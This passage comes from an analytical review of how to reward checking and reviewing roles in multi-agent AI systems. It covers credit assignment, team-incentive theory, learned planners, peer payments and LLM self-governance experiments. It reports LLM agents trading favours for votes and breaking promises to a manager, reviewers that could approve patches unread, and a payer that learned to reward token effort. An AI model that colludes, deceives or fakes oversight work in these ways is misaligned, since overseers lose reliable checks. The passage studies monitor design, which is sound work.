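Few experiments give credit to a checking role. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes MALT, which trains a generator, a verifier and a refiner, each with its own scoring rubric. It reports a 14% improvement over a single agent, but someone has to design the rubrics by hand for each task. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) uses Shapley values to analyse a system in which agents propose strategies and a jury of agents scores them. The largest agent contributed by scoring strategies while smaller agents solved the tasks, so Shapley values can reflect the value of judging. But the paper uses them to measure contributions, not to train the agents.

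The closest test is in *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026). Groups of small models searched software documentation for 20 planted contradictions, and each group's answer was the combined list of its members' claims. The Shapley value takes little compute to calculate in this setup, because the designer can leave an agent's claims off the list without running anything again.

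One of their examples shows how the rules differ. Each real contradiction adds 0.25 to the group's score, and each false claim subtracts 0.0625. The last column lists leave-one-out credit for comparison.

| Agent's claims | Own score | Team reward | Shapley value | Leave-one-out credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two real, one of them also found by the second agent | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| The shared real one and one false | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
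| Three false | −0.19 | 0.25 | −0.19 | −0.19 |

The team reward pays the third agent for three false alarms. Leave-one-out credit pays nobody for the contradiction that two agents found, since the group would still have it if either one were removed. Likewise, in the running example, two copies of one model reviewing the same patch would each get a leave-one-out credit of zero if they always caught the same faults, although together they add 4.80 dollars. The Shapley value gives each of them 0.80.

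He et al. trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 40 steps under each rule. Their Shapley version mixes in some team reward and passes half of each positive credit to agents whose messages the claim cites. The table gives results for groups of four on new documents.

| Training | Contradictions found | Claims that were correct | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 33.3% | 10.5 |
| Own score | 5.5% | 12.2% | 7.7 |
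| Team reward | 8.3% | 15.3% | 10.9 |
| Shapley credit | 9.2% | 58.4% | 15.9 |

The F1 score combines the first two columns and partly explains the large number of false claims, because an extra claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current score. At a score of 10.5, a claim with a 6% chance of being right is worth making. The model trained on its own score more than doubled its F1 when working alone, but groups of such models did worse than untrained groups.

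Shapley credit clearly made the agents more careful about what they reported. It had less effect on how many of the 20 contradictions they found, which rose from about 1.2 to 1.8. In groups of eight, the F1 score rose only from 19.5 to 20.1. The agents were also checking documents full of contradictions, so the experiment provides little evidence about how to keep a checker working when errors are rare.

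### When a check finds nothing

A careful review of a sound patch changes nothing, so every rule based on results gives it no credit, the same as approving the patch unread. In the running example, 92 of 100 careful reviews get no credit, including the few that miss a fault. Reviewing a sound patch is still worthwhile, because the reviewer can't know in advance that it is sound.

Averaging over many patches can solve this. The other eight reviews each prevent 60 dollars of damage, so careful reading earns an average credit of 4.80 dollars per patch and skipping earns nothing. Training that responds to the average will favour reading, even though most reviews earn no credit.

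When faults are rare, it takes many more reviews to tell a careful reviewer from an idle one. Suppose one patch in 1,000 is faulty but each fault costs 6,000 dollars. A review is still worth 4.80 dollars on average, but the designer now needs about 5,000 reviews instead of 46 to meet the same standard as before, because either way the designer must see about four catches. Credit based on results is therefore least informative about rare disasters, and preventing these may be the main reason for having a checker.

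Rescaling the rewards in each group of attempts to a standard spread, as in the training by Agarwal and colleagues, can also make training discourage a behavior that raises the average reward. Suppose a reviewer makes eight attempts at each patch, reads the patch in four of them, and loses 2 dollars from its reward each time it reads. On a sound patch, the four attempts that read score −1 after rescaling and the four that skip reading score +1. On a faulty patch where three of the four attempts that read find the fault, those four average +0.76 and the other four average −0.76. With nine sound patches for every faulty one, training pushes the reviewer to stop reading, although reading earns it an average of 2.80 dollars per patch after costs.

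Dividing all rewards by one common figure would avoid this, because a 60-dollar catch would keep its full weight. Li and colleagues also pass each credit through a function that flattens large values. That suits answers that are either right or wrong, but it would shrink the credit for the rare catches that make reviewing worthwhile.

Averaging can't correct a counterfactual that leaves out part of what the checker does. Suppose the author agents keep their fault rate at 1% only because someone reviews their patches, and would return to 10% if the reviews stopped. Measured by removing the reviewer from one finished patch, its contribution is 0.48 dollars. Removing it for good would cut the value of a patch from 9.88 dollars to 4, a loss of 5.88. To measure this larger contribution, the designer would have to stop the reviews for some author agents, keep training them, and see how many more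 faults they write.

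## Subsidies, taxes and who bears the cost

Rewarding a checker for what it contributes leaves open who pays the reward. In the running example, a bounty of 15 dollars per fault found costs an average of 1.20 dollars per review, just enough to cover the reviewer's loss. The table shows how much better or worse off each agent is than with no review, depending on who pays the 1.20 dollars.

| Source of the money | Reviewer | Author of the patch | Each of the other four | Outside payer |
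|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpaid review) | −$1.20 | +$0.80 | +$0.80 | – |
| Outside subsidy | $0 | +$0.80 | +$0.80 | −$1.20 |
| Levy of $0.20 on all six | −$0.20 | +$0.60 | +$0.60 | – |
| Levy of $0.24 on everyone but the reviewer | $0 | +$0.56 | +$0.56 | – |
| Fine of $15 on the author per fault found | $0 | −$0.40 | +$0.80 | – |

Every row adds up to 2.80 dollars, because a review produces a benefit of 4.80 dollars and costs 2 dollars. An outside subsidy makes most sense when whoever pays it gets the benefit. If the client bears the 60-dollar damage from faults, the agents gain nothing from a review, but the client gains 4.80 dollars and can pay the reviewer 2 dollars and keep 2.80.

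A levy on all six agents leaves the reviewer 0.20 dollars worse off than if nobody had reviewed the patch. If the reviewer is exempt and the other five pay 0.24 dollars each, the reviewer breaks even and the others each gain 0.56 dollars. Raising the charge to 0.33 dollars, with a bounty of about 20.80 dollars, would leave all six agents 0.47 dollars better off.

A levy can make everyone better off only if the review is worth its cost, which here requires a fault rate above about 4%. The fund also needs a reserve, because the levy covers the bounties only on average. Over 100 reviews, the levy raises 120 dollars, enough for the expected eight bounties, but there is an 18% chance that the fund will have to pay 11 or more.

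Fining the author agent for each fault found needs no reserve, since each fine pays for one bounty. It also gives the author a reason to write carefully. But at a 10% fault rate, the author loses $0.40 on average when its patch is reviewed, so it has a reason to avoid review.

Fines on careless reviewers are a worse source of income. Suppose again that the designer re-checks 20% of reviews, which costs 1.20 dollars per patch, and charges 75 dollars for a missed fault. The fines bring in 1.50 dollars per patch from reviewers that approve everything unread, but only 0.30 from careful ones. The fines would therefore stop covering the cost of the re-checks if they made reviewers careful.

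### Checking and taking part

The incentive to check depends on how much more the reviewer gains by reviewing than by skipping, while the willingness to take part depends on how much more its owner gains by joining the scheme than by staying out. A payment can affect one without the other. If the reviewer owes a 0.20-dollar levy whether or not it reads the patch, a bounty slightly above 15 dollars still makes reading worthwhile, but the owner would rather stay out. A fixed wage of 3 dollars for holding the post of reviewer would persuade the owner to join but give the reviewer no reason to read anything.

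Rotating the reviewer role gives every agent a reason to take part in the arrangement. If each of the six agents reviews one patch in turn, each gains 2.80 dollars over a full cycle, whether the group charges all six, exempts the reviewer or has no levy. But an agent still saves 1.20 dollars by skipping its turn, so the group still needs a bounty or some other incentive to check.

Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment*, simulated rotating a more expensive duty, punishing free-riders. Their agents sit on a grid, play a public goods game in overlapping groups of five, and tend to copy neighbours that earn more. Some contributors in each group are punishers, who together pay as much as the free-riders lose in fines. When punishing was a permanent role, free-riders took over the grid. Under the same settings, they disappeared when contributors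 punished at random half the time, and also when contributors swapped roles after every round.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to punishers getting relief between turns, while others carry the burden. Their agents always punish when it is their turn, so the simulation doesn't test the temptation to skip. Placing the agents on a grid also helped. When they mixed freely, cooperation could take over only if contributors made up more than half the population at the start.

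Rotation is also less attractive when agents differ in skill. If one of the six catches only 40% of faults, its turn adds 0.40 dollars to the group's earnings after costs, while a better reviewer in its place would add 2.80. To have its best reviewer do all the reviewing, a group has to compensate that reviewer, for example through a levy on the other agents.

### When pay has to add up to output

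These levies and bounties require the designer to know who found each fault. Holmstrom studied the harder case in which pay can depend only on the team's total output, x. Each agent i chooses an effort aᵢ at a cost vᵢ(aᵢ) and receives a payment sᵢ(x). The payments always add up to x (budget balance). Efforts are efficient if they maximise output minus the total cost of effort. Holmstrom proved that with two or more agents, if output and costs change smoothly with effort, no such payment rule makes the efficient efforts an equilibrium.

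The reason is easiest to see when payments also change smoothly with output. At the efficient point, a little more effort by any agent costs that agent exactly what it adds to output. The agent will choose that effort only if its pay rises by one dollar for each extra dollar of output. With n agents, total pay must therefore rise by n dollars for each extra dollar of output, but budget balance lets it rise by only one.

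Payment rules with sudden jumps don't avoid this problem. Suppose output falls slightly because one agent slacked. Nobody knows which one, so each agent's pay must fall by enough to deter it from slacking. With n agents, the cuts would have to total about n times the loss in output, but budget balance limits them to the loss itself.

In the running example, a skipped review costs the group 4.80 dollars and saves the agent 2 dollars. Deterring all six agents takes 12 dollars in cuts, far more than the 4.80 the group loses. Deterring two agents takes only 4 dollars, so equal shares are enough to make a pair review. This works only because a review is all or nothing. If the two agents could choose how thoroughly to read, they would still read less thoroughly than is best for the pair.

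A payment rule can work if total payments are allowed to be less than output. For example, each agent could receive a fixed sum when output reaches the efficient level and nothing when it falls short. Any agent that slacks forfeits its whole payment. Each agent's sum has to exceed its cost of effort, but the sums can still add up to less than the team produces.

This is expensive for the six coding agents because a patch can fail even after a careful review. Suppose each agent writes and reviews one patch, and all six receive a prize only if every patch is sound. That happens 89% of the time when everyone reviews and 81% when one agent skips. The prize must therefore be about 27.70 dollars per agent, or 166 dollars in all, while the group earns an average of 52.80 dollars per round. To break even, the designer would have to collect about 15.70 dollars from each agent beforehand, and in one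 round in nine all six would lose that money even though they had done their reviews.

The designer would also gain 7.20 dollars from one skipped review, because it lowers the group's earnings by 4.80 dollars but lowers the average prize payout by 12 dollars.

Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, shows that Holmstrom's solution does not generally work for agents that dislike risk. He suggests a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one agent after a poor result and, to balance the budget, gives the remaining agent what the others lose. This threat can motivate an owner that fears a large loss. It would do little to motivate a model trained to maximise its average reward, because a lottery in which each agent is equally likely to escape gives the same average reward as equal shares.

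### A monitor that keeps what is left

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz gave a different answer ten years before Holmstrom, in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). In their account, one member of the team specialises in monitoring the others, can change their pay or replace them, and keeps the residual, which is whatever remains after paying them. Nobody else has to check this member's work, because it loses its own money if it monitors carelessly.

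Suppose the reviewer pays each author agent 4 dollars per patch, which is what an unreviewed patch is worth, and keeps the rest of the patch's value. After subtracting the cost of its effort, the reviewer earns an average of 2.80 dollars per patch if it reviews and nothing if it doesn't. It will review whenever a review is worth its cost to the group. Leave-one-out credit has the same effect but needs an extra 4.80 dollars per patch from outside. Paying the author a fixed amount needs no outside money because the author's pay no longer depends on the result.

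For the same reason, the author agent no longer has an incentive to write carefully, so the monitor has to provide one. If the monitor can withhold the 4 dollars when a patch is faulty, it gains 4 dollars from every false alarm. Something the monitor doesn't control, such as a test that the patch fails, must therefore determine whether the fault is real.

A monitor must also be able to bear losses. When a fault gets through, the reviewer loses 56 dollars on that patch. If its owner can avoid paying losses above some limit, careful reading, which costs 2 dollars, is worthwhile only when that limit is more than 25 dollars per fault.

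Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, analyses a supervisor that receives a salary and a share β of the team's measured output. In this theoretical model, monitoring makes the measurement more accurate but doesn't increase the output. The supervisor's best amount of monitoring is

β × σ × √(G × r / 2k),

where σ is the noise in measuring output, G is a factor that grows with the size of the team, k is the cost of monitoring and r is the supervisor's dislike of risk. A larger share leads to more monitoring only because the supervisor wants steadier pay. If r is zero, it does no monitoring at all, however large its share.

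Ray argues that machines may be risk-averse too, for example because a very low payoff could use up an agent's budget and shut it down. That could be true of an agent that has to fund its operation from its earnings. A supervisor trained on average reward would be risk-neutral unless the designer built in risk aversion. Unlike the monitoring in Ray's model, reviewing patches raises output directly, so a large enough share can motivate even a risk-neutral reviewer.

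Ray's simpler model without a supervisor shows how a principal can avoid the budget-balance constraint. If the noise in measured output grows with the square of the team's size, the best bonus for each agent is half the value of any extra output. Six agents together then receive bonuses worth three times the extra output, and the principal recovers the excess by lowering their fixed pay. If measurement gets noisier for other reasons, the principal does best to keep the same bonus and use fewer agents.

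### When rewards cost nothing to create

Rewards in training do not have to satisfy budget balance, because nobody has to fund them. Each agent can therefore receive the group's full reward, which gives it the full incentives that Holmstrom's argument requires.

A checker's special claim to the residual also matters less, because the designer can give it to the checker as a reward and still give the author agents a full stake in the result.

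An agent in training also can't refuse to take part, so a fixed levy on its reward has no effect. Subtracting 0.20 from the reward for every attempt leaves the differences between those rewards unchanged. A levy changes behaviour only if it depends on what the agent does.

A drawback of free rewards is that they give no warning when faults are too rare to justify a review. If a group paid for such reviews with a levy, it would find that the levy left some members worse off. A designer who rewards reviewers with points wouldn't see this, and could train a reviewer to read every patch even though doing so isn't worthwhile.

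Budget balance becomes a constraint again when agents belong to different owners, or when the reward is a scarce resource, such as computing time that the designer moves from the author agents to the reviewer.

### Planners that learn what to pay

The designer may not know the right rewards and penalties in advance. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) let a program, the planner, learn them. Two learning agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. The planner sees both choices and can then raise or lower each agent's reward by up to 3 points.

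The planner tries to maximise the sum of the agents' original rewards, minus a small penalty for the size of its payments. The payments aren't counted in that sum of rewards and affect it only by changing what the agents learn. The planner therefore predicts how a payment will change each agent's next learning step, and adjusts its payments to steer those steps towards a higher sum.

Baumann and colleagues tried this on three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent does better by defecting whatever the other agent does. In Chicken, defecting is worthwhile only against a cooperator. In Stag Hunt, cooperating is best if the other agent also cooperates, but risky because it may defect. The table gives the probability that both agents cooperate at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

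| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Planner whose payments must sum to zero | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner that estimates its effects from observed play | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |
| Planner switched off halfway | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

The third row shows the effect of revenue neutrality, which made almost no difference in Chicken but lowered cooperation by about 7 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 30 in Stag Hunt. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the most effective step in Stag Hunt is to make joint defection less attractive and joint cooperation more attractive. A revenue-neutral planner can do neither, because it can only move points from one agent to the other.

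However, moving points between the agents could have been enough. With the payoffs in the experiment, taking slightly more than 1 point from a lone defector and giving it to the cooperator makes cooperating the better choice in all three games, whatever the other agent does. The planner could transfer up to 3. The Stag Hunt results also varied widely, which would fit seven runs with nearly full cooperation and three with none. In the failed runs, the planner probably did not learn the right transfer before the agents had stopped cooperating.

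Unpaid reviewing resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma because an agent saves money by skipping reviews, whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, cooperation collapsed once the planner stopped intervening, so a designer should expect to keep paying for reviews. The payments did become small, because the planner switched from rewarding cooperation to threatening defectors once defection was rare, and it seldom had to carry out the threat.

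That saving may not carry over to reviewing, because the planner automatically has data on every choice, while a designer of reviews must spend resources to get it. The fourth row gives another reason for caution. When the planner had to estimate its effects from observed play, its average payment per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose from 0.77 to 3.31, and cooperation still fell. The controller that Agarwal and colleagues used doesn't need such estimates because it chooses among fixed reward tables.

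### Agents that pay each other

The agents that benefit from a task could also pay for it themselves. Researchers often study this in Cleanup, a game in which agents earn a point for each apple they pick. As waste builds up in a nearby river, apples grow more slowly and eventually stop growing. Cleaning the river earns no points and takes an agent away from the orchard, but everyone's harvest depends on it.

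Selfish agents did badly in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020), which trained populations of 30 agents that played Cleanup in groups of five. The average total for a selfish population was −9.9 points. A total can be negative because agents can give up 1 point to take 50 from another.

McKee and colleagues then added a term to each agent's reward that depended on the other agents' earnings. Populations of equally altruistic agents averaged 563.8 points. The best mixed populations averaged 1,938.5, and their agents were mostly altruistic, to differing degrees. In effect, the designer supplied the incentive to clean by changing the training signal. In the equally altruistic populations, a small share of the agents received most of the reward, so a larger total did not mean that every agent benefited.

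Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, kept the agents selfish but let them reward each other. Each agent learns how to act and how much to reward the others for their actions. Training repeats the following steps.

1. The agents play and pay each other.
2. Each agent updates its behaviour, counting the payments it received as part of its reward.
3. The agents play again with their updated behaviour.
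4. Each agent changes its payments in the direction that would have raised its own earnings in the second round, less what it paid out in the first.

The second round of play matters because a payment takes effect only after the recipient has learned from it. In other experiments, Yang and colleagues treated paying as an ordinary action. Agents sometimes learned to use payments, but the results varied widely between training runs.

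In Cleanup, two agents trained with the new method harvested almost as much as a pair trained centrally to maximise their joint reward. One agent cleaned the river, while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Pairs using ordinary reinforcement learning also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples. These results come from five training runs.

The payer did not always distinguish successful cleaning from failed attempts. Yang and colleagues tested it at intervals during training with two scripted partners, one that cleaned waste and one that fired the cleaning beam but missed. For much of training, it paid the successful cleaner much more. After 40,000 episodes it also paid the partner that missed, probably because its real partner now always cleaned successfully and it had lost the ability to tell the two apart. An author agent that pays a consistently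 careful reviewer could start paying for token reviews in the same way. Letting the partner fail occasionally might prevent this, and planting errors in the work under review would give the author agent similar practice.

Voluntary payment works best when the payer gets most of the benefit, as the apple picker does. If each of the six coding agents keeps the earnings from its own patches, a review is worth 4.80 dollars to the author and costs the reviewer 2, so both gain at any price in between. If they share earnings equally, each agent gains only 0.80 dollars from the review, and the author would have to pay 1.20 to cover the rest of the reviewer's cost. Two agents could split that price and each come out ahead, but each would prefer to let others pay.

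In this method, recipients cannot refuse a payment, and nothing stops an agent from using payments to exploit the others. Yang and colleagues list both as open problems. They add that the cost of paying can drive payments to zero before the payer has benefited.

### Funds that members pay into

When the benefit is spread across agents, they could set up a common fund for reviews or sanctions. If payment is voluntary, the fund has its own free-rider problem. Suppose the five agents that aren't reviewing are asked for 0.24 dollars each, and the fund buys as many reviews as it can afford. An agent's 0.24 dollars pays for a fifth of a review, which returns 0.16 dollars to that agent. Each agent is therefore 0.08 dollars better off not paying, whatever the others do, so the fund ends up empty.

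Agents may also be tempted to let others pay for a sanction fund, and the fund's sanctions can be used to deter this. Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, simulated agents on a grid that copied more successful neighbours. Payers gave 1 unit to a common pot and 1 unit to a sanction fund. Bystanders gave to the pot but not to the fund, and free-riders gave to neither. In one set of simulations, free-riders paid a full fine and bystanders paid half.

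With a full fine of 1.99, a bystander lost 0.995 in fines but saved 1 by not paying into the fund, so payers died out and the fund went into deficit. With a full fine of 2.01, a bystander lost 1.005, slightly more than it saved, so bystanders died out and the fund ran a surplus. The two simulations looked almost the same after 100 steps and took about 10,000 to settle, so a designer who tested such a fund briefly could easily misjudge it.

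Perc found that bystanders damaged the fund more than free-riders did. Under suitable settings, the fund stayed solvent while up to half the population contributed nothing to either pool, but even a small fraction of surviving bystanders made it unsustainable. Removing the bystanders was not always enough, because a small fine could leave so many free-riders that the fund still ran a deficit.

The simulation imposes every fine automatically, at no cost for finding offenders. This assumption is more realistic for a fund than for reviews, because collecting payments in advance shows who has paid, even when there is nobody to punish. For the six coding agents, a fine of more than $0.08 would make paying the $0.24 worthwhile, since part of the payment comes back as better patches. A marketplace operator can avoid the need for such fines by deducting the levy before paying out earnings.

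## Who sets the rules

Every scheme so far contains numbers that someone has to choose, such as the size of a bounty, the share of reviews to re-check or the levy on each patch. A human designer has usually chosen them, but the designer can instead leave the choice to a planner that searches for rules, a monitor that decides case by case, or a vote among the agents.

| Rule-setter | What it knows | What it wants | Who can correct it |
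|---|---|---|---|
| Human designer | What a fault costs, but little about how the agents will respond | Whatever serves its employer, which may not be what the client needs | Employers, clients and regulators, often only after a loss |
| Planner | How agents responded to many rules under the conditions of the search | A high score on a formula that people wrote | Whoever runs the search, if they notice that the rules no longer work |
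| Monitor with discretion | The case in front of it, sometimes including the author agent's reasoning | Whatever its training or its owner rewarded | The designer, by limiting its options, or the agents, if they elect it |
| Agents by vote | Current conditions and their own costs | Their own rewards | The agents at the next vote, or a designer with a veto |

### Searching for rules and voting on them

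Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, compared a planner with a vote. They tested groups of six agents, all running OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-120B, in three environments. In a gridworld, two teams gathered materials for building projects and could attack or steal. In a trading game, agents with private stocks and goals swapped goods in pairs. In a public goods game, each agent received 10 tokens a round, and the experimenters multiplied the common pot by 1.5 and split it equally. An agent could also spend a token to take 3 from another agent. In all three environments, a program called the overseer removed the worst-performing agent every ten turns.

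Some groups had no rules. Others started with none and voted on changes every ten turns. Each agent could propose up to two changes, which passed by simple majority without debate. The remaining groups followed rules that a planner had evolved beforehand. Over 30 iterations, a language model wrote sets of rules, a simulated game scored each set, and the model revised the promising ones.

The score was 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict. The table gives the average over ten runs.

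| Environment | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods game | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.420 | 0.438 |

The evolved rules did much better than the voted ones in the gridworld and the public goods game. The differences in trading were small enough to be due to chance. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that no general rule helps in trading, because whether a trade is good depends on what each trader privately has and needs.

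In the public goods game, the evolved rules required agents to contribute all 10 tokens, to announce this, and to spend one token punishing anyone who had contributed less. The voting agents preferred minimum contributions and redistribution. In 30 voting runs across the three environments, they never proposed that agents should pay to punish each other, but in 29 of those runs they adopted penalties that the overseer or the game's software was supposed to impose. Neither could do this, so the penalties were never imposed.

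Niranjani and colleagues conclude that a self-governing group is reluctant to pass sanctions against its own members. It seems more likely that the agents were willing to have sanctions as long as someone else bore the cost, which is the second-order free-rider problem. Trading also had no punishment action to propose.

The planner also had an easier job. Its instructions contained the scoring formula and stated that full contribution was best for the group. The voting agents had to work this out during the game, while trying not to be the poorest when the overseer arrived. If they first voted after round 10, a third of the agents' turns were already over, because the groups shrank as the game went on.

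The experiment tests contributions and sanctions, not checking. As in the earlier token games, every agent could see the others' contributions for free, so the rule "contribute 10 tokens" is much easier to enforce than "review every patch carefully".

### When conditions change

In another 90 runs of the public goods game, Niranjani and colleagues varied the multiplier. The evolved rules stayed the same, while the voting agents made new rules in every run.

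| Multiplier | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

When the multiplier is 0.75, every 10 tokens in the pot come back as 7.5, so the group does best by contributing nothing. The evolved rules still required agents to contribute everything, and they fell from best to worst. Niranjani and colleagues argue that voted rules hold up better because the agents can see the multiplier and change their rules to suit it.

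The published scores allow a rough check of this, because each contributed token changes the group's wealth by a known amount and each punishment token reduces it by 4. The estimates below are calculated backwards from those scores.

| | Tokens contributed, multiplier 1.5 | Tokens contributed, multiplier 0.75 | Punishment tokens per run, 1.5 | Punishment tokens per run, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
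| No rules | 13% | about 0% | 50 | 70 |
| Voted rules | 35% | 35% | 25 | 15 |
| Evolved rules | 97% | 99% | about 0 | about 0 |

The paper's appendix reports no punishment in any public goods run, but the paper's scores contradict this. At a multiplier of 1, contributions don't change the group's total wealth, yet groups without rules ended up poorer than they should have been. The missing wealth and the deduction for conflict both imply about 58 punishment tokens per run.

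If these estimates are right, agents under the voted rules kept contributing about a third of their tokens after contributing had become wasteful, while agents without rules stopped. The voted rules did better than no rules because agents wasted less on punishing each other, and better than the evolved rules because they had always called for smaller contributions. The evolved punishment rule also can't explain much of the planner's success, since agents followed the first rule and hardly ever used the punishment rule.

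The score rose slightly, from 0.470 to 0.477, even though the evolved rules had become outdated and an agent's earnings per round had fallen from 15 tokens to 7.5. The formula measures productivity relative to what full contribution would earn, and that target fell along with the earnings.

The six coding agents could have the same problem with a rule to review every patch, which is worthwhile at a 10% fault rate but not at 1%. An outside rule can adapt if it includes a condition, such as "review every patch while the estimated fault rate is above 4%" or "contribute if the multiplier is above 1". The planner had no reason to include a condition on the multiplier, because every game in its search used a multiplier of 1.5.

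### A planner that learned from votes

In an earlier project, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), groups of four people played an investment game with a common pot. The planner's objective was to divide the pot in a way that players would vote for. One player received 10 coins a round, and the other three received between 2 and 10 each.

The researchers trained neural networks to imitate earlier players, including how they voted. The planner then learned a rule that won as many of these simulated votes as possible. Finally, new players tried the learned rule and a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play under again.

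| Rival rule | Vote for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| Payment in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Payment by the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 54.5% |
| Decisions by people trained for about an hour | 63.3% |
| Rule from a planner trained on simulated rational players | 57.2% |

The learned rule mostly paid people according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. It won by the smallest margin against the rival rule most like it, and the two did about equally well where starting wealth was most unequal.

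The planner trained on rational players failed because the people it governed behaved differently. When wealth was unequal, it paid mainly the three poorer players, who could outvote the richest. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and the rule lost the vote. A planner for AI agents could fail in a similar way if its simulated agents responded to prices more than real models do. Su's agents, for example, hardly responded to a promised bonus. Niranjani and colleagues avoided this problem by searching with the same model that later played the games, but a designer who replaces the model would have to search again. Their 30 test games, at roughly two hours each, would add up to about 60 hours of simulation.

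People still choose a planner's goal. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) also developed its planner with human players, but had it maximise their total surplus from a shared resource instead of the number of votes it received from them. People can correct a planner more easily if they can read its rules. Koster's rule has no memory, so a chart can show how it divides the pot for any set of contributions. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) turns a more complex learned policy into simple allocation rules after training.

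Koster and colleagues see the method as a way to develop policies, with elected people then deciding whether to implement them. They say they do not support "AI government".

### How much discretion to give a monitor

A monitor that is free to use its own judgment can consider details that no general rule covers, but it may use that freedom for its own ends. Bergemann and colleagues work through this trade-off in an example with a human, a capable author agent and a weaker monitor.

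Suppose the author agent chooses a setting for a program. The right setting is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the author knows it. The human's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen setting and the right one. The author prefers a setting that is too high by b, and the monitor prefers one that is too high by w. The monitor doesn't know the right setting, but it learns the author's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning. The human can let the monitor do one of three things:

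- approve the author's choice or reject it, in which case the program uses a setting of 0.5;
- limit the range of settings from which the author can choose;
- set the author's rewards.

When the author's bias is 0.3 and the monitor's is 0.1, a monitor that can only approve or reject will approve, because the author's choice is only 0.2 away from the monitor's preferred setting. The human loses 0.3² = 0.09, slightly more than the average loss of 0.083 from a rejection. If the monitor can set limits, it caps the setting at 0.9, and the human's loss falls to 0.063. If it can set rewards, it charges the author 0.4 per unit, which lowers the author's choice by 0.2, exactly to the monitor's preferred setting. The human then loses 0.1² = 0.01.

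When the author is unbiased, letting the monitor set rewards does harm, because the monitor pushes an already good choice up by 0.1. Approval does the human no harm in this case.

| What the monitor may do | Human's loss, author bias 0.3 | Human's loss, unbiased author |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0.090 | 0 |
| Limit the range | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| Set rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

If the human doesn't know whether the author is biased, the best choice depends on how likely that is. With these numbers, approval alone is best if the chance of bias is below about 9%, limits are best between 9% and 12%, and rewards are best above 12%. If the monitor's bias is 0.2 instead of 0.1, letting the monitor set rewards is best only when the chance of a biased author is above 44%.

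### Managers that agents elect

The agents could also choose the monitor and replace it if it does badly. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a public goods game with five agents. One agent, the manager, sees what each of the others contributed and can spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishments and 10 on rewards. Each token changes the target's earnings by 3. In most of the games with a manager, the agents elect one every five rounds, after campaign speeches and private messages. The six models used, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3, were all older than the best models available at the time.

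Communication may explain most of the improvement seen in games with a manager, because those games also let agents talk. Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of turns with neither a manager nor talking, 95% with talking alone, and 100% with a manager. Qwen Plus contributed nothing at first, but reached 62% with talking alone and between 56% and 76% with a manager.

Paying the manager a salary of 5 tokens a round made agents in five of the six models offer favours for votes more often.

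| Model | Deals offered per 100 agent-turns, no salary | With salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

The agents kept only 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from vote to reward. Secrecy had a smaller effect. When punished agents could not see who had punished them or why, the rate of broken promises rose from zero to 2.0% for Claude, 2.4% for GPT-4o and 4.3% for Grok. The researchers ran each condition at most five times and reported no measure of variation between runs, so differences this small may be due to chance.

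Elections almost never changed the manager. Groups whose agents all ran the same model kept their manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48. Seyedin and colleagues attribute this to challengers splitting the opposing vote, and they conclude that elections don't correct bad leadership. But agents in the mixed groups contributed in 99% to 100% of turns, so they may have had little reason to want a new manager. A better test would be to put a bad manager in office, such as one that punishes the largest contributors, and see whether the agents vote it out.

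Author agents that elect their reviewer would also have a reason to choose one that finds few faults if they pay a fine for every fault found, as in one of the schemes for funding bounties.

### The case for self-government

Elinor Ostrom studied how people manage fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) cites large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world that challenge the presumption that governments always manage such resources better than their users do. Ostrom looked for specific rules that long-lasting systems shared but found only broader principles.

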